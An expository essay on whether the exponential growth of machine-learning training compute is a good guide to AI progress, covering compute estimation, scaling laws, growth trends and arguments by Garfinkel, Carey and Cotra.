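# What the growth of machine-learning compute tells us about progress in AI

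## Compute, machine learning and AI as three different things

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things that people normally need intelligence to do. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a system learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs for a task. In discussions of AI, the word usually refers to the operations used to train a machine-learning system.

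The compute used in the largest training runs has grown exponentially since about 2012. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Many people read that growth as a measure of how fast AI is advancing. Their reading depends on two inferences, that machine-learning systems improve as compute grows and that AI as a whole improves as machine-learning systems do.

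### Training

Most prominent AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large networks have many billions of them. Training is the search for parameter values that make the network's output useful.

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the network uses its parameters and the preceding tokens to calculate, at each position in the text, a probability for every token that might come next. The backward pass then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made the true next token more probable. The training program shifts every parameter a little in that direction and goes on to the next batch of text. A full training run repeats these steps over billions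 or trillions of tokens.

### How to count compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions or multiplications. A machine that runs at one petaflop/s performs 10^15 operations a second. In a day, it performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, which is one petaflop/s-day. Like a kilowatt-hour, this unit is a rate multiplied by a time.

Developers often do not publish the compute of a training run, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI showed how with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's developers had reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips (GPUs). Each chip had a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely reach their peak, because they spend part of the time waiting for data, and OpenAI assumed that these ran at 33% of it. The estimate is then:

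2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

That is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. (The bare product is nearer 0.0057. OpenAI rounded the number of operations before converting it.)

OpenAI also checked the figure by counting the operations directly. AlexNet's training set held 1.2 million images, the network went through the set 90 times, and one forward pass on one image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step is two operations, and including the backward pass triples the number of operations. This method gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The two methods often agree well when there is enough information to use both. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is accurate enough to plot a 300,000-fold rise but not to rank two models of similar size.

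For language models there is a shorter route. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule that the field still uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, adding four, because it needs gradients (measures of how the error responds to small changes) for both the parameters and the inputs of each layer, as *CWM* (2025) sets out in its derivation.

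The European Commission (2025) works several examples in its guidelines for companies under the EU's AI Act. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a small model by current standards, and its training took some 150,000 times as many operations as AlexNet's.

The rule ignores most of the compute used by attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that this compute was typically under 10% of the total, but it grows with the length of text the model handles at once. The rule also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their parameter count should include only the active ones.

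Estimates also depend on what people count. OpenAI counted each addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of numerical precision, and the European Commission does the same. For the most heavily trained models, the Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It does not require developers to count exploratory experiments that serve only to inform the researchers. A model's training compute can therefore be much smaller than the compute its developer used to work out how to train it.

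### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers train a modern language model in stages. The first, pretraining, is the next-token exercise described above, on a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as the source of the intelligence that the other techniques mostly harness.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model produces many attempts at a task, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A checking program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. (Jared Kaplan,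 who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now chief science officer at Anthropic.)

The balance between the stages has been shifting. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) states that the later stages typically need much less compute than pretraining. Two years later, the International AI Safety Report reported that developers were increasingly trying to improve capabilities through work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

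Inference is the use of a trained model. It requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model would need roughly 4 × 10^12 FLOP to write a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it first wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Inference compute can therefore rise steeply, and answers can improve, without any change in the model's training compute.

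A single answer uses far less compute than a training run. Training that small model took as much compute as about 20 billion of the short answers. But popular services handle enormous numbers of requests, and Sastry and colleagues judged that by 2024 most AI compute already went to inference.

### Loss and benchmarks

Researchers measure what training has achieved in two main ways. The first is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, researchers hold back some text from training. Kaplan and colleagues held back about 660 million of their 23 billion tokens. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each held-back token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. At one in four, the loss would be about 1.39.

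Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. It is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two models in this example have perplexities of 8 and 4. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Loss describes the model at the end of pretraining, and Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

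A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks test the finished system, so their scores reflect every stage of training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, covers many benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), software work (SWE-bench), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), planning (PlanBench) and household robotics (BEHAVIOR-1K). Each has its own scale, so a ten-point rise on one is not equivalent to a ten-point rise on another. Researchers have tried to address this with broader measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete.

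### What AI has included besides machine learning

AI began as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and for decades many of its best-known programs did not learn. Some relied on search, such as chess programs that look ahead through possible moves and replies and pick the move that leads to the best position. Others relied on logic, such as Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote in the mid-1950s and which proved mathematical theorems by applying rules of inference. Planning programs start from a goal and a list of actions, each with its conditions and effects, and look for a sequence that reaches the goal.

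Researchers in knowledge representation looked for ways to write down facts so that a program could reason with them. One result was the expert system, in which programmers entered a specialist's knowledge, such as a doctor's, as a long list of if–then rules. Roboticists worked on sensing, grasping and movement, where a program has to cope with a changing physical world.

Machine learning has been part of AI from early on. Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network, in the late 1950s, and in the 1980s researchers adopted backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass. Sastry and colleagues attribute the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the use of GPUs, which let researchers train much larger networks. AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and over the following years neural networks displaced older methods in speech recognition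 and translation. Language models then made it possible for a single system to answer questions, write programs and do many other tasks.

Some newer AI systems still use older methods. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in 2017, combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. But machine learning now dominates the field so much that people often use "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably.

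This habit affects the evidence on compute. OpenAI extended its chart of training compute back to 1959, but the chart covers only trained systems, so it omits expert systems, which attracted substantial investment in their day. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own work. Their focus on deep learning, which needs far more compute than techniques such as classical planning, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. They justify this focus by arguing that deep learning now predominates.

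### From compute to AI in two steps

Inferring AI progress from compute growth takes two steps: from growth in compute to growth in machine-learning (ML) capability, and from there to growth in general AI capability. ML capability is how well machine-learning systems perform on the tasks used to measure them. General AI capability is how much of the range of human cognitive work AI systems can do, including unfamiliar tasks and tasks in the physical world.

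Compute comes first in the chain partly for convenience. OpenAI named three drivers of AI progress (algorithms, data and compute) and tracked compute because it is much easier to quantify than the other two. It also listed important results that needed very little compute, including the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days.

At each step, from compute to machine learning and from machine learning to AI, a weak claim is that the second tends to rise when the first does, and a stronger one is that they rise at comparable rates. Inferring the pace of AI progress directly from the growth of compute requires the stronger claim at both steps.

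Compute can grow with little gain in ML capability, even if any such gain would carry over fully to AI as a whole. Suppose a laboratory has only 22 million tokens of text, the smallest amount that Kaplan and colleagues tried, and enlarges its model from 100 million parameters to a billion. Each pass over the text would then take ten times as many operations. By the formula they fitted to their results, the loss would fall by only about 0.2%, because the shortage of data limits the model. With ample text, the same enlargement would cut the loss by about 16%.

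Models can also improve with no increase in training compute, and a chart of compute would not show that improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10^19 FLOP, they found that better data had raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs had raised it 3.7-fold.

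AI's uneven abilities in 2025 show the problem with the second step. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year. But the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people, and robots failed at nearly nine in ten real household tasks, according to the United Nations University's summary of the AI Index. Even if extra compute had produced the entire gain in mathematics, making the first step sound for that subject, a forecaster who went on to the second would have been wrong about clock reading and household tasks.

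## The case that compute growth is a guide to capability growth

### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

People who treat compute growth as a guide to AI progress often start from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which plots the training compute of 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. Eight dealt mainly with images, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNets and Xception. Two translated text, one recognised speech and four played games. The game-playing systems were DQN, which played Atari games, a bot for the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. OpenAI picked well-known systems that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail for an estimate. A few were much smaller, such as DQN, which used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute.

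The 3.4-month doubling is OpenAI's line of best fit, and it amounts to roughly tenfold growth a year. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, training compute rose more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power about every two years, it would have risen sevenfold. (Some accounts give slightly different figures because the first version of the post, which AI Impacts quotes, had a 3.5-month doubling and an 18-month Moore's law.)

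Faster chips account for part of the rise, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. The large-scale results of the next two years used 10 to 100, and Neural Architecture Search, a project that used one network to design others, used 800 GPUs for 28 days.

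OpenAI tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than the size of data centres, because it thought this number was the most likely to correlate with the power of the best models. It wrote that in many areas more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. It concluded that as long as the trend lasted, people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities".

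The trend had room to continue, since the largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it urgent to work on safety and misuse. This argument requires only a fair chance that much more compute will produce much more capable systems, not an exact relation between the two. Later progress has confirmed this, as no system of 2018 could have solved the olympiad problems that a language model solved in 2025. The researcher Ben Garfinkel expected much less progress based on the same data, largely because the trend looked bound to stop soon, according to *On AI and Compute*, a commentary on the debate.

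In OpenAI's extension of the chart back to 1959, compute doubled only about every two years until 2012. The "AI winters", when funding and confidence collapsed, hardly affected this trend. Compute kept growing while many people thought the field had stalled, which is a difficulty for using it to track progress. But these older estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten, and the winter of the late 1980s followed partly from disappointment with expert systems, which the chart omits.

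### The historical argument

OpenAI's chart shows how fast compute grew, but little about what the extra compute achieved. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, addressed that question in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation had proved the most effective, by a large margin.

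The explanation starts from the falling price of computation. Over a single research project, the available compute hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what human experts know. Over a somewhat longer period, far more compute becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake programs made of hand-written knowledge, which mostly can't. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as compute grows.

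In chess, for example, the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalled that they were dismayed and played down the result as "brute force". Search and learning from self-play brought similar success in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

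Sutton's argument covers more of AI than machine learning, since the 1997 chess program relied mainly on search. It therefore lends some support to the step from machine learning to AI as well as the step from compute to machine learning. However, Sutton explained only which kind of method wins in the long run, not how much better a program becomes with ten times the compute. Sutton also chose his examples in hindsight from successes, and two of them are board games, where exact rules and a clear winner let a program generate as much practice as its developers can pay for.

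### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how quickly models improve as compute grows, at least as measured by pretraining loss. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its number of parameters, its training data and its compute, which means that each tenfold increase in one of these reduces the loss by the same proportion. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's depth or width mattered little.

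Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised these results at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Together they make up the reducible loss. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

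To find out what tenfold compute buys, we also need the rule that compute is about 6 × N × D. A developer with ten times the compute has to divide the increase between a larger model and more text. Minimising L for a fixed N × D gives the best division:

- N grows as compute^(β/(α+β)), or compute^0.45, so the model becomes 2.8 times larger.
- D grows as compute^(α/(α+β)), or compute^0.55, so the training text becomes 3.5 times longer.
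- Both reducible terms then shrink in proportion to compute^(−αβ/(α+β)), or compute^−0.154.

Since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The table applies this to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
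| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 198 billion | 560 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 17.5 trillion |
| Loss from finite model | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| Loss from finite data | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.080 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.937 | 1.863 | 1.812 |

The total loss falls by only about 4% at the first step and 3% at the second, because E, the irreducible loss, makes up most of it. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. These returns are small for such large increases in compute, but they are regular, which matters more for forecasting than their size.

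The loss that the formula predicts also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a model four times the size of Chinchilla, on about a fifth as much text, which took nearly the same compute. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993. Dividing the compute better therefore lowered the predicted loss by 0.057, more than three-quarters of the reduction Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. Compute is a reliable guide to loss only among models whose developers use similar methods and have enough good text.

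### From a falling loss to particular abilities

Within those limits, developers can forecast loss well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Kaplan still recommends loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

However, people mostly want to forecast what a model will be able to do, and a smooth fall in loss may not mean a smooth rise in any one ability, partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a smaller model gives these answers a probability of 10% while a larger model gives them 90%. The larger model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss is only about 0.002 lower. That is 3% of the fall that Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute,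 which is too small to notice on a chart of loss.

Another reason is that many tasks require a chain of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^20. When *p* is 0.80, the model succeeds about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. Accuracy on each step improves gradually, but someone who records only finished tasks would see almost no success and then a rapid rise.

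Not all of GPT-4's results followed the trend from smaller models. OpenAI's researchers extrapolated its success on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on one reasoning test, earlier models had become worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Scaling laws are therefore better evidence that models will keep improving than of when a model will be able to do a particular job.

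### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a February 2025 blog post called *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", as PC Gamer reported. Those resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.

If intelligence is *k* × log₁₀(resources), each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, *k*. Resources that grow tenfold a year add *k* every year, and resources that grow fivefold a year add about 0.7*k*. Exponential growth in compute then produces steady growth in intelligence. Under this rule, compute is a useful guide to the pace of progress, but a 300,000-fold rise in compute produces only about five and a half equal steps in capability.

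Altman did not think this made the spending poor value. He also argued in the post that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. As an example, he said that the price per token had dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

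Altman gave no unit for intelligence, so nobody can test the rule without choosing one. Scaling laws fit the rule if we measure intelligence as the negative logarithm of the reducible loss, which rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If we use the loss itself, they don't fit, because each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, as in the table.

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers another test of Altman's rule. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024 while training compute has grown exponentially, as the rule predicts. But the best score rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI fits a single trend to training compute since 2020, so faster growth in training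 compute does not explain the difference. Altman's rule can accommodate this because it counts inference compute as well.

### How fast training compute has grown

Later researchers, with more data, found slower growth than OpenAI had. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that it doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022, or grew about fourfold a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at that rate, compared with 100,000-fold at OpenAI's rate of tenfold a year.

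Some of the same researchers founded Epoch AI, which repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It found that compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by compute when they came out. Compute for these models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the whole period, but growth slowed to about 4.2 a year around 2018.

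The slowdown helps explain OpenAI's figure, since OpenAI's data came entirely from the fast years. Growth may have slowed because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the chips already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. It left out AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute went into simulated games and they distort the trend. With both included, compute grew only 3.3-fold a year after 2018. AlphaGo Zero is also the end point of OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise.

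GPT-4's training compute fits growth of four or five times a year much better than OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If compute had grown four or five times a year from there, the largest model would have used 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant ten doublings in that time and a model of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some 15 times Epoch AI's estimate.

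In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012, which also works out to almost exactly fivefold growth a year.

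Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fivefold annual growth in training compute would cut the reducible loss by about 22% a year, as long as developers could also find 2.4 times as much good text each year as the year before.

Most of this growth has come from spending. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, which together increase training compute roughly fivefold a year. Sutton's argument rested on the falling price of computation. At these rates, falling prices alone would double training compute only every 1.7 years. The rest of the trend depends on companies' willingness to spend several times more each year.

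Training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, after which training compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

### Training runs and installed compute

Compute per training run differs from the total compute installed worldwide, and news reports about "AI compute" may refer to either. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, measured the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant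 and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The stock of chips in use grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
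| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| All installed AI compute, latest year | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while, because a developer can give a run a larger share of the chips or more time on them. At the rates in the table, the largest run's share of the world's compute would nearly double every year, but that share is still small. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so at OpenAI's assumed 33% utilisation the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about 12 days. The leading developers have also been acquiring chips faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's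 computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The supply of chips therefore does not immediately limit the size of a run, though runs cannot grow faster than the stock indefinitely.

It is less clear whether the largest training runs still produce the best models. In the early 2020s, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute consistently led to stronger models. Epoch AI says this relation is steadily breaking down because developers now also rely on synthetic data, later stages of training, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

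Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in December 2026 that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP each. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan credited the gap to rapid algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. If Kaplan is right, the total compute a company owns may be a better guide to capability than the compute of a single run, the reverse of what OpenAI judged in 2018.

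## The case that fast compute growth is a sign of low returns

OpenAI's 2018 figures can also be a reason for pessimism. If a field needs about ten times as much compute every year to keep up its rate of progress, each increase achieves little, and progress will slow when nobody can afford the next one. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put forward this interpretation in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* soon after OpenAI's post appeared, and regarded it as the default one.

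### Garfinkel's argument

Before OpenAI published its figures, people had watched AI improve for about six years and had a rough idea of how fast compute was growing. The figures showed that compute had grown much faster than they thought. But the figures did not change what AlexNet or AlphaGo Zero could do, so each increase in compute must have produced less progress than people had believed.

Suppose that AI improved by ten points on some scale of capability over those six years, and that compute caused all of the improvement. The return on each doubling depends on how many doublings there were:

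- If compute grew 7-fold, as under Moore's law, it doubled 2.8 times, and each doubling added about 3.6 points.
- If compute grew 300,000-fold, it doubled 18.2 times, and each doubling added about 0.55 points.

Faster growth is also harder to sustain. Compute can keep growing as long as chips get cheaper, but faster growth that depends on much larger budgets every year ends when budgets reach the most that anyone will spend.

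For his forecast, Garfinkel borrowed OpenAI's assumption that growing compute is one of the main drivers of progress. If so, progress should slow down when compute growth does, and AI should be less advanced by then than people had hoped. In the example, six more years of growth at the pace of Moore's law would add only about 1.5 points, while someone who still believed in 3.6 points per doubling would expect ten.

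The size of the slowdown depends on how much of the progress came from compute. If better methods produced half of the ten points, each doubling of compute added only 0.27 points. The next six years would still bring nearly six points if methods kept improving at the same rate. A low return on compute is then less of a threat to progress, because progress depends less on compute.

Garfinkel added that OpenAI's data covered only the projects with the most resources. If progress depends more on the compute that a typical talented researcher can use, the data imply little about the future in either direction.

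### Drugs, crops and computer chips

Garfinkel called pessimism the default because people usually react that way to rapidly rising inputs in other fields. One example is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) in drug discovery. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though laboratory tools had improved enormously. Drug companies treat the rise in spending as a problem, and few people would cite it as evidence that many new medicines are coming.

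Garfinkel's other example is a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of improvement by the research effort behind it. In semiconductors, chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They found falling research productivity in agriculture too.

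The semiconductor case also weakens Garfinkel's conclusion. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, yet chips improved at a roughly constant exponential rate for more than 40 years and changed the world economy. The industry could sustain this because its research effort had to grow by only about 7% a year, whereas OpenAI's trend required growth of about 900% a year. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the trend could not last, but weaker evidence that its results would disappoint.

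### How precisely anyone can observe capability

*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to Garfinkel, treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the effectiveness of its algorithms. OpenAI estimated that compute had grown 300,000-fold, about 43,000 times the 7-fold growth that Moore's law would have produced. People who raise their estimate of compute that much must also lower their estimate of algorithms or raise their estimate of capability. Garfinkel in effect concluded that algorithms were worse than people had thought. *On AI and Compute* points out that nobody can measure capability exactly, so part of the correction could be a higher estimate of capability, since the systems of 2018 may have been better than they looked.

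This is only a partial defence, and its author accepted that marking down the algorithms was probably the right default. A reader objected that the equation describes how good algorithms are at a given time, whereas Garfinkel's argument is about how fast capability rises with compute. We can infer little from a slow rise about how good the algorithms already are.

Another reader asked what would follow if everyone trusted some measure of the distance to human-level AI. The author replied that Garfinkel would then be right, as long as people had already known roughly where AI stood on that measure and how fast it was improving. The same reader argued that forecasters who extrapolate from visible progress and had not known how fast compute was growing should predict later dates.

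The dispute therefore depends on what a forecast is based on. Forecasters who extrapolate from the rate of past progress have reason to expect a slowdown once compute grows more slowly. Those who instead estimate how much compute human-level AI would require can ignore the past rate of return, because fast growth means that AI reaches that amount sooner.

### Compute on the scale of a human brain

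Garfinkel knew of this threshold argument and doubted it. The argument requires a sound estimate of the necessary compute, a reason to think that compute will reach that level before its growth stalls, and a reason to think that that much compute would be nearly sufficient. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three convincing at once.

Ryan Carey had already worked out some possible thresholds in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). Suppose an AI system learned as efficiently as a human brain, with similar built-in knowledge and data. If its developers could afford enough compute to simulate a brain for 18 years, the system should be able to learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an 18-year-old.

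The threshold is then the brain's operations per second multiplied by the 5.7 × 10^8 seconds in 18 years. Carey used estimates of the brain's speed that ranged from 3 × 10^13 operations a second, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, to 10^25, for a simulation that includes the chemistry inside cells, with a median of 10^18. *On AI and Compute* preferred figures near the bottom of the range, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 10^16, because the higher ones count the operations needed to simulate a brain in physical detail rather than the useful computation it does.

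Carey also allowed for the possibility that machines learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, a person would need 285 years to play that many.

| Estimate of the brain's speed (FLOP per second) | 18 years (FLOP) | 285 years (FLOP) | Training runs that came near |
|---|---|---|---|
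| 3 × 10^13 (Moravec) | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 | AlphaGo Zero (2017) exceeded the 18-year figure |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) exceeded the 18-year figure, and Grok 4 (2025) the 285-year figure |
| 10^18 (Carey's median) | 5.7 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^27 | Grok 4 almost reached the 18-year figure |
| 10^25 (with cell chemistry) | 5.7 × 10^33 | 9.0 × 10^34 | None |

Carey's highest threshold was the compute needed to simulate the evolution of all nervous systems, estimated at between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Carey thought AI would need much less, because human designers supply most of the algorithm using almost no compute. A reader of *On AI and Compute* was less sure, because what machine-learning researchers call training often includes a long search for a good network design, and that search resembles evolution more than it resembles one person's childhood.

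Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built the most detailed forecast of this kind in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, then projected when better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make that training affordable. The anchors ran from about 10^24 FLOP, for a human lifetime, to about 10^41, for evolution, but Cotra gave these two only 5% and 10% of the weight.

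Cotra gave most weight to the estimates in between. For these, Cotra assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. The result depends heavily on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on whether it has done well. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, while a model that runs a company might get none for months. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, revised in 2022 to about 2040.

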